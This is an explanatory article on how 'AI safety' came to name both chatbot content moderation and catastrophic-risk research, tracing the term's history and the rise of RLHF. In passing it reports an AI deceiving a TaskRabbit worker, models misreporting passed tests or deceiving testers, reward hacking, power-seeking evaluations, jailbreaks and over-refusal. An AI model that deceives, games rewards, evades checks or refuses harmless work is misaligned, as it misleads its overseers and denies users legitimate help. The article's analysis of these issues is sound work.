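# How "AI safety" came to mean both chatbot content moderation and catastrophic-risk research

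## What chatbot moderation and catastrophic-risk research each do

"AI safety" refers to work that aims to keep artificial-intelligence systems from doing harm, but people disagree about which harms it covers. Companies that run chatbots (programs that answer written questions in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude) use the term for the rules on what a chatbot may write and the checks that enforce them. Researchers who worry about much more powerful systems use it for the question of whether AI could help kill a great many people or escape human control. Others have unequal treatment in mind, such as lending software that scores one ethnic group below another.

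"AI safety" covers both a chatbot declining to write a joke about an ethnic group and a laboratory testing whether the same chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. Often one company does both and reports them together. A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical example. Its summary covers the model's ability to help with biological weapons, its tendency to refuse harmless requests and its even-handedness on political questions. Some people in the field dislike using one term for both kinds of work. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, as wanting one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' software to make fair loans.

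### Deciding what a chatbot may say

Content moderation means deciding what a chatbot may produce and enforcing the decision. It starts with a written policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using the company's models to incite hatred, harass people, write erotica, fake product reviews or design nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers a similar mix, with harassment, weapons development and real-money gambling all under the heading "Protect people".

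Staff then look for the policy's weak points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company works with outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health to put difficult prompts to the model and check the answers against the rules. Before the 2024 US election, one such exercise looked at when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that sent people with voting questions to an authoritative source, rather than by making Claude refuse to answer.

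The next layer of moderation is training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and developers train the model on those judgments. A refusal, in which the chatbot declines a request, can come from this training, from the company's instructions to the model, or from a separate filter. Anthropic does not always want Claude to refuse. For conversations about self-harm, it worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with some care instead of shutting the conversation down.

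The filters are mostly classifiers, separate models that label a prompt or an answer as allowed or forbidden. Anthropic runs several during a conversation, each meant to detect one kind of harm. If a classifier flags a probable attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the background text that guides Claude's replies, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply. For uploaded pictures, software compares a digital fingerprint of each image with a database of known child sexual abuse material. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words), so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many innocent users. Over-refusal is when a chatbot declines a harmless request, such as a novelist's question about poisons, because it resembles a forbidden one.

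Finally, moderation includes action against accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The total is a poor measure of how much hateful or dangerous material people asked for, because it also includes accounts that broke the commercial terms or signed up from countries Anthropic does not serve. Yet *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic's help page for banned customers, describes bans on all these grounds as part of the company's "safety process".

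Most of this resembles trust and safety, the profession that handles abuse, hate speech, sexual content and fraud on online platforms. Its ordinary tools are a rulebook, automated detection, user reports, bans and appeals. Parts of Claude's service fall under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining proactive detection with user reports, as online platforms do. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that trust and safety teams, building on academic research, did foundational AI safety work and that the term "AI safety" was always broad.

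Bias mitigation aims to reduce an AI system's unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups. It needs a different kind of test from moderation because a biased answer may break no rule when read alone. If a chatbot gives a woman slightly more timid career advice than a man, a classifier would stop neither answer, and the bias shows only when someone compares the two. Anthropic tests for this by adding a person's gender, race or religion to questions about jobs and healthcare and checking whether the answers change. For political bias, its staff pose prompts from opposing viewpoints and score the replies for factuality, comprehensiveness, equivalency and consistency. This is the part of the work most exposed to the charge of "woke AI", a conservative label for AI that critics say carries progressive politics.

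### Research on catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the narrower and more severe risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Either could happen in two ways. People could misuse an AI system, for example to build a weapon, or they could lose control of the system itself.

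*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument about the second route. As systems become more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Developers already find it hard to specify goals exactly, and a system can learn a goal that its training rewarded but its developers never wanted. Since money, computing power and other resources help with almost any goal, systems with quite different goals may all try to gather them, at people's expense. Every step is open to dispute, and much of the research investigates how far each one holds.

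Some catastrophic-risk research tests models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's scheme for chemical and biological weapons has two levels, CB-1 for help in making known weapons and CB-2 for help in making novel ones. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's results for a November 2026 model. Teams that included experts on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) used the model's help on a demanding research task. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, against 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher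 number would have counted as crossing the line. That complaint seems fair, and the participants' own view of what they could have done alone is also weak evidence.

Alignment researchers study how to get an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, though some people use "alignment" more loosely to mean shared values in general. RLHF is one tool, but its weakness is that it relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a proposed way around this called debate, in which a model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself. A human who could not have judged the answer directly then decides who won. Researchers can test such a method on subjects where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an available expert, who then grades the result.

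Interpretability research tries to trace how a model's internal workings get it from input to output. It matters most when a model's behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do later.

Finally, some rules govern when a company may release a model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets capability thresholds and commits to adding security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches one. For example, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

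### Three cases

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for an ethnic slur, another asks for help with a pathogen, and a model being tested by its developer misleads the testers without writing a forbidden word. The same questions have quite different answers in these three cases.

| | Ethnic slur | Help with a pathogen | Model that deceives its testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | The person or group that the slur targets | Mostly people who never touched the chatbot | The testers, then everyone who relies on their verdict |
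| How many? | Few at a time, many times over | Usually nobody; at worst, thousands or more | Unknown; at worst, everybody |
| Who decides? | Staff who write the usage policy | Staff and outside experts, against a capability threshold | Researchers who compare the model's account with what it did |
| What counts as success? | Hateful requests fail and harmless ones get an answer | No would-be attacker gains real help | The model behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking |

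When a user asks a chatbot for a slur, nearly everything relevant is visible in the transcript. The decision is hard because people disagree about values and context: a historian, a novelist and a bully may all want the same word. The company can tolerate some mistakes, both in refusing legitimate requests and in allowing harmful ones, so a percentage is a sensible measure. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely over-refused, and that it gave harmless answers to single prompts slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on questions about illegal drugs.

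A high refusal rate is much less reassuring when the request is for help making a pathogen, because one success by the wrong person could outweigh a million correct refusals. The dispute about this risk is whether the model adds anything to what a competent person could find out alone. Refusals can't settle it, since a model may refuse a task it could do well. The refusals that moderators want can therefore get in the way of measuring what a model can do, and testers sometimes want them removed. When Anthropic measured how well Opus 5.5 could plan a covert influence operation, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training.

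A content filter can't catch the third model's failure. A programming assistant might, for example, fail to get a piece of software to work and report that all the tests passed. The report is polite and contains nothing dangerous, so someone has to check it against the record of what the program did to find that it is false. The harm in this case is a wasted afternoon. The worry is that a more capable system might mislead testers about its own abilities or aims, and that a release decision would then rest on misleading test results. Good behaviour under test can't rule this out, which is the main reason for wanting to look inside the model. Tests for deception are nonetheless grouped with moderation tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) puts mental health, attempts to get round refusals, and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users" under the heading "Model Safety".

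### Safety and security

Engineers in older fields distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against people who mean harm. A sprinkler system is part of a building's safety, and a lock is part of its security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message with a known formula. Bob receives *m′*, calculates CRC(*m′*), and knows that something went wrong if the result differs from *S*. This works against noise but fails against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key *k* as well as the message, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve can't produce without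 the key.

Lin and colleagues apply the distinction between safety and security to AI. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. (Since 2025 "AI security" has also served as a replacement name for "AI safety", a separate usage.) This distinction is useful, but it does not separate moderation from catastrophic-risk research, because Lin and colleagues count both a chatbot's toxic or discriminatory output and existential threats from misaligned systems as safety problems. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, is a security problem whether its author wants insults or malicious code.

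The three cases also don't divide neatly into safety and security. The deceptive model has no outside attacker, so by definition it is a safety problem. But its testers are closer to Bob facing Eve than to Bob facing noise, because the errors they are looking for may be able to get past the check. The pathogen request is hard to classify because a person who simply asks and gets an answer has bad intentions but has attacked nothing. Lin and colleagues place misuse where safety and security meet.

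Moderation and catastrophic-risk research overlap most in their methods for dealing with misuse. Developers can use the same usage policy, classifiers and bans against hate speech and weapons misuse, and can remove both hateful passages and dangerous technical information from training data. The exceptions differ, however. Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted filters, so access depends on who is asking as well as what they ask.

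Outside misuse, moderation and catastrophic-risk research help each other less. A perfect record on slurs is no evidence that a model reports honestly on its own work, and an honest model could still be crude about ethnic groups. Moderation rules can also hinder the research. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" under the same "Protect people" heading as harassment and weapons, and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its authorisation, so an outsider who tests a model for dangerous behaviour without permission can lose their account.

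## How "AI safety" became the name of a field, to 2021

The first people to study how to control a machine smarter than its makers used other names for the subject. Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI" in the early 2000s for a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that would do people good rather than harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, still used that phrase in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a comment in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*.

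"AI safety" was also coming into use. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces the term to about 2014 and to researchers' fears of existential risk, and documents from January 2015 fit that account. That month the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, listed "AI researchers from academia and industry" and "AI safety researchers" separately among the guests. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, named three of the safety researchers: Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. So "AI safety researchers" meant people who worried about superintelligence, as distinct from people who built AI.

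The conference also led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 8,000 people signed it, including many who built AI for a living. The letter called for AI that was "robust and beneficial" and mentioned neither "AI safety" nor extinction. Elon Musk used the phrase days later, when he gave the institute $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The organisers' web page about the meeting, dated October, is headed *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), though the heading may have been added later.

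"Alignment" spread more slowly. In the thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher known as davidad traced it to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A MIRI staff member recalled that Russell had suggested the term and that MIRI dropped "value" so that people wouldn't mistake teaching a machine human values for the whole problem. Russell later denied coining the name. Paul Christiano, another early researcher, preferred "AI control" in 2016, then renamed his blog. A newsletter in April 2018 and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site that opened that July, made "AI alignment" the usual term among people worried about existential risk. In 2021 David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote in his doctoral thesis that the term had overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific.

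### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June, did more than any other paper to give "AI safety" a technical meaning. It deals with accidents in machine learning, the method by which software learns from data or trial and error. It defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that can arise when people design a system badly, and its running example is a robot that cleans an office. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah both worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and their co-authors included Christiano.

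Some accidents happen because the designer gave the robot the wrong objective, meaning the score it learns to maximise. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because doing so doesn't lower its score. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. In reward hacking, the robot finds an easy but unintended way to get a high score. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess up.

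A designer may know what counts as good behaviour but be unable to check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. For example, a cleaning robot should throw out a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask its owner about every object, but that would be impractical.

The remaining two problems arise from learning. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing disaster. A cleaning robot can experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means performing well on data that differ from the training data. For example, a robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals could do a lot of harm by using them in an office. The robot should also recognise when it is performing badly so that it can be cautious or ask for help.

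Obvious fixes tend to fail in instructive ways. To prevent side effects, a designer might subtract points according to *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state and its original state. But the robot would then resist every change to the room, including changes made by other people. A better method is to compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot followed some passive policy, π_null. But doing nothing is not always passive, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy. A researcher could test such ideas in simulation within weeks, which was much of the paper's appeal.

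"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include extinction among its five problems. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, but argue that invoking such cases is unnecessary and can lead to speculation. The paper mentions MIRI and Bostrom's institute near the end, under "Futurist Community".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions offensive speech in half a sentence, as an example of distributional shift. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) might write something offensive while rating it harmless with high confidence. The paper lists fairness, privacy and "abuse", meaning the use of AI to attack or harm people, as related problems. Under its definition, a chatbot insulting someone would count as an accident, but a person using one to make a weapon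 would fall outside the paper's subject.

### Was the name a bid for respectability?

Krueger later argued in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to try to make work on existential risk legitimate, by broadening it to include such things as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback. He was therefore close to events, but he presents the explanation as his own view and cites no one who admitted to such a plan.

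Several documents support him. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. This worked, and in Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of a podcast interview, Amodei said that the press had treated the paper as the work of serious engineers and that even Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic about long-term risks, had praised it.

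The case made for the Musk-funded grants also varied with the audience. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* (2015), a post inviting effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) to apply, cited Bostrom's book and existential risk as part of the motivation. When the institute announced 37 grants, its president, Max Tegmark, told reporters that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI" (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, 2015). Christiano held one of the grants when he worked on the paper.

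The dates fit Krueger's claim less well. In January 2015 "AI safety" already referred to the Bostrom and Yudkowsky camp, so the name came before the widening. A respectable label would have helped the open letter most, but the letter used different wording.

Amodei's own account of his motives also suggests that he was not campaigning on behalf of the AI safety community. He told Conn that he became interested through speech recognisers that failed on unfamiliar accents, and through Google's photo software labelling black people as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test straight away, and he described this as a disagreement "with the AI safety community". However, he also thought that Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what would happen if the same five problems occurred in a system more powerful than humans, and he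 hoped that the practical work would shed light on those scenarios.

On balance, Krueger seems right about the effect and about some people wanting it. The documents do not show anyone choosing the name for that purpose, though people seldom write such motives down. The wider meaning also did not fully take hold. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still defines the field by long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and in the next sentence cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the field's landmark. Krueger, however, thinks the dilution went far enough that researchers had to popularise the term "existential safety" to undo it.

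### Fairness research and trust and safety

Amodei treated the gorilla labels as distributional shift: the software had seen too few dark-skinned people in training. Another group of researchers studied this kind of failure as a form of discrimination. They held a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning from 2014, and a conference, now known as FAccT, from 2018. Many worked in universities, at Microsoft Research or at the AI Now Institute in New York. Their vocabulary came more from discrimination law than from robotics, and included terms such as "protected group" and "disparate impact".

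One early definition shows how their problem differed. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, or *D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*). Here *d* measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, such as lending, and *D* measures how differently the system *M* treats them. The hard part is agreeing on *d*, which is as much a moral and political question as a technical one.

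A system can fail a test of this kind without any accident occurring. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs' overall accuracy looked respectable, but their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people often treat such research as outside AI safety or marginal to it. The separate meetings and employers of these years also fit poorly with Alondra Nelson's claim that the term was always broad.

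Trust and safety developed separately from both groups, inside companies, first at online marketplaces such as eBay, which had to deal with fraud, and then at social networks. By 2019 Facebook counted about 30,000 people working on "safety and security", roughly half of them reviewing content. Far fewer people were researching AI accidents or superintelligence. Lawyers, policy staff and moderators held their own conferences on content moderation from 2018 and formed a professional association in 2020. They talked about violations, enforcement and appeals, and by "safety" they meant protecting users from one another. AI was mainly a tool for them, used in classifiers that looked for hate speech or nudity in posts.

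### "Short-term" and "long-term" safety

For several years researchers divided worries about AI into "short-term" ones, about systems already in use or nearly so, and "long-term" ones, about AGI and superintelligence. At the White House's AI symposia in the summer of 2016, Conn noticed that researchers insisted only short-term issues deserved discussion, but then raised control, transparency and bias, which would also matter for advanced systems. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

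The labels were not very stable. When Olah announced the five problems in June 2016, he called them "long-term research questions" that were minor at the time but would be important later. In August, Amodei agreed with Conn that the same paper was about shorter-term issues. Both descriptions were reasonable, because the problems already existed in minor forms and the authors expected them to grow.

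Krueger objects that this vocabulary grouped AI ethics with work on crash-proof cars, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other, and that it assumed existential risk was far off. The second objection seems more important to me, because the labels conflate how soon a harm might come with how bad it would be. Someone who expected dangerous AI within ten years did not fit naturally into this scheme.

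## How AI companies put both kinds of work under one name, 2022–2023

Until about 2021, researchers on superintelligence, biased software and abusive posts mostly worked separately. Their subjects came together when companies began to offer programs that could draw or write almost anything, because the companies had to decide what those programs should not produce. In 2022 companies announced many of these decisions as safety measures, starting with those for image generators.

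In April 2022, OpenAI unveiled DALL·E 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Its list of safety measures included limits on violent, hateful and sexual images and on realistic pictures of real people's faces. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. It also filtered users' requests and at first gave access to only a small group. In July it changed the system so that a request for a chief executive, for example, would produce people of more varied sex and race, and announced the change under a headline that paired reducing bias with improving safety. The two aims could conflict, because taking sexual pictures out of the training data had removed more pictures of women than of men, and the generator drew women less often as a result. OpenAI compensated by giving the remaining pictures of women more weight.

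Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for public download in August 2022, came with a classifier called the "safety checker". Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered it that autumn and found that it checked for sexual content but not violence.

OpenAI already used "safety" to refer to much larger risks. In its 2018 Charter, it expressed concern about a race to build AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", a passage it repeated in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In 2022, OpenAI was therefore using "safety" both for keeping nudity out of pictures and for precautions around the arrival of AGI. The two uses still appeared in separate documents, but a method of training language models brought them together.

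### How RLHF works

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page, so when told to write a story, it might produce more instructions to write stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, a model that does what a user asks. The company's Alignment team ran the project, and Christiano, who had since left OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

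The process began with written guidelines, which OpenAI gave to about 40 contractors hired to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A harmless answer should not lead to injury, broken equipment or environmental damage, denigrate a group, threaten anyone or include sexual material that nobody had requested. "Harmless" therefore covered both accidents like those of the cleaning robot and breaches of an online platform's rules. For borderline cases, the guidelines offered a test: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant"?

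The contractors first wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

OpenAI used those pairs to train a reward model, a separate program that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two answers' numbers stands for the chance that a contractor would prefer one to the other:

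*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being ranked higher. A response with a one-point lead has a 73% chance, and one with a three-point lead has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses contractors ranked higher tend to score higher.

In the last stage of training, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model produces strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted the penalty β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) from the score. The penalty grows when the new model π gives an answer a much higher probability than π₀, the earlier model that only imitated the contractors.

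The method worked well on the qualities the contractors cared about most. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the model should have used only the text in front of it, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The method did less to reduce offensive output. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer when it didn't. On tests of gender and other stereotypes, it did no better than GPT-3.

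### Three qualities in one number

In an invented example, a user asks for a wedding toast that teases a Scottish father-in-law. One answer is funny and accurate but relies on a joke about stingy Scots. Another is kind but includes a made-up story about him. The third is a refusal. A contractor privately marks each answer out of 10 for doing what the user asked, for honesty and for being inoffensive, then combines the marks into one score. The table uses two sets of weights. One gives 60% to doing what the user asked and 20% to each of the other qualities, and the other gives 20% to doing what the user asked and 40% to each of the others.

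| Answer | Does what is asked | Honest | Inoffensive | Score, weights 60/20/20 | Score, weights 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast with the ethnic joke | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Toast with the made-up story | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

With the first weights, the toast with the ethnic joke ranks first and the refusal ranks last. With the second, the refusal ranks first and the two toasts tie at 6.0, although one is rude and the other is false. The training algorithm can't use that score to determine which fault to correct.

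Real contractors ranked whole answers instead of adding up marks like this, so the weights were implicit in the guidelines and in their own judgment. They also ticked separate boxes, for example if an answer denigrated a protected group, but the reward was still one number. The reversal in the example is realistic. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what a user asked even when it was harmful. When the prompt asked for as much bias as possible, its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's.

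Outsiders sometimes noticed only one of the three qualities. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calls the reward model a "censor" model. The name fits what companies later did with it, but the reward model also rewarded accuracy and following instructions. OpenAI could have used the same procedure with different guidelines to train a model to be as insulting as possible.

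### Why an alignment method became a tool of content policy

Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others published the modern form of the method in 2017, using people's judgments to teach simulated robots and Atari game players. One simulated figure learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula but easy to judge by comparing two attempts. Much the same is true of a tactful answer or a hateful one. A company that wanted to teach a language model a content policy could therefore use the same method, though it needed new guidelines and contractors.

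The Alignment team's definitions also made reducing offensive answers part of alignment work, because Ouyang and colleagues counted staying truthful and not being "biased, toxic, or otherwise harmful" among a user's implicit intentions. In practice, OpenAI narrowed "harmful" to what contractors could recognise in the answer itself. It had at first asked them whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer. Contractors instead marked whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, denigrated a protected group, or contained sexual or violent material, categories close to those a content moderator uses.

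The small amount of computing required probably mattered as well. Training the largest InstructGPT model against the reward model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), while the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. With under 2% of the computing, OpenAI got a model much better suited to its customers' prompts. Axios attributes the partial fixes known as "guardrails" to haste, since companies racing to sell their products were unwilling to spend months and large sums retraining the underlying models. That explanation fits the filters better than it fits RLHF, which is itself additional training and improved the product as well as restraining it.

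The researchers had another reason, which had little to do with offensive answers. RLHF was a building block in several proposals for controlling superhuman systems, and using it on real customers would show what worked. They admitted that current models don't pose the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. The case for practising on current products therefore depends on how well the lessons carry over to superhuman systems, and InstructGPT provided only modest evidence on that. It followed instructions in other languages and about computer code, although such examples were rare in its training.

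Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about whose intentions the model had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. The prompts came from customers, many of them from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts.

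### ChatGPT

The InstructGPT team noted that RLHF could teach a model to refuse requests, but left this for later and warned that the model might refuse innocuous requests too. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests. It launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022 and gained a million users within about five days.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by following the InstructGPT procedure, but with conversations instead of single prompts. Trainers wrote both sides of a dialogue, then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI's announcement compared the two models' answers to a question about how to bully a man called John Doe. InstructGPT offered suggestions, while ChatGPT declined and said that bullying is never acceptable. OpenAI also ran a classifier over the conversations to warn about or block some kinds of content.

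Millions of people thus encountered a method from alignment research when a chatbot politely refused their requests. Some enjoyed getting around the refusals, and some soon complained of political bias. In December 2022, Christiano warned that using alignment techniques to make chatbots inoffensive could turn people against alignment. Most users had no reason to connect the refusals with superintelligence.

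### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* is the clearest early case of a company covering all the meanings of "safety" in one document. Under the heading "GPT-4 Observed Safety Challenges", it lists twelve risks. The table gives them in OpenAI's order and shows the kind of work closest to each.

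| OpenAI's heading | What it covers | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Confident false statements | Accuracy |
| Harmful content | Hate speech, self-harm advice, erotic or violent material, help in planning attacks | Content moderation |
| Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service | Stereotypes, unfair decisions, worse service in some languages | Bias mitigation |
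| Disinformation and influence operations | Persuasive messages meant to mislead | Content moderation |
| Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | Help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Catastrophic risk |
| Privacy | Identifying private individuals | Data protection |
| Cybersecurity | Phishing emails, finding flaws in code | AI security |
| Potential for risky emergent behaviors | Long-term planning, power-seeking, self-copying | Catastrophic risk |
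| Interactions with other systems | GPT-4 using outside tools, many firms relying on the same advice | Several |
| Economic impacts | Lost jobs, lower wages, inequality | Labour policy |
| Acceleration | Companies and countries racing to build AI | Catastrophic risk, indirectly |
| Overreliance | Users who stop checking the answers | Accuracy |

OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, published in March 2023, covers hateful content in the second entry of its list of risks and power-seeking in the eighth. A footnote explains that the categories overlap and are not meant as an ideal classification. OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts to test the model in a single exercise, from fields including fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, biological risk and education. The acknowledgements thank both Dan Hendrycks, who ran an organisation concerned with human extinction, and Paul Röttger,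 who studied the detection of hate speech.

The tests differed a good deal from one risk to another. For hate speech and advice on self-harm, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers, then used classifiers and people to count how often the prompts worked. For power-seeking, it gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a system, with a little money and a rented server, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked if it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

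ARC found these versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. OpenAI stated that this result was limited because ARC could not give the model extra training for the task and never tested the released version.

OpenAI's remedies mostly targeted content. It filtered erotic text out of the training data and then used RLHF, but found that after RLHF alone, GPT-4 still answered some harmful requests and refused some innocuous ones. It therefore added a second source of reward based on a written content policy. Staff wrote a rubric for a type of request, and a copy of GPT-4 used it to sort each answer into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content, or a safe and useful reply. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. To teach the model where the line was, OpenAI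 also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible.

The report's headline safety figures come from this work. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, and on a standard set of difficult prompts it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI calls the released version "significantly safer" than the early one, meaning that it was harder to get harmful content from it. The report gives no such figure for power-seeking. The released version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that weakness in these respects had held back the versions ARC tested. The released version may therefore have been slightly less safe in ARC's sense, even though it produced less harmful content.

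OpenAI also had some doubts about using "safety" to mean content moderation. It noted that a biased classifier might label a harmless love story "unsafe" because the couple are queer, and that companies sometimes call content "unwanted" when the user wants it but the company doesn't.

OpenAI had good reasons to use a single document. Customers and officials needed one account of what could go wrong, and some risks have the same remedy. But a reader who takes the figures for forbidden content as a measure of every risk on the list will be misled.

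### Safety teams and their names

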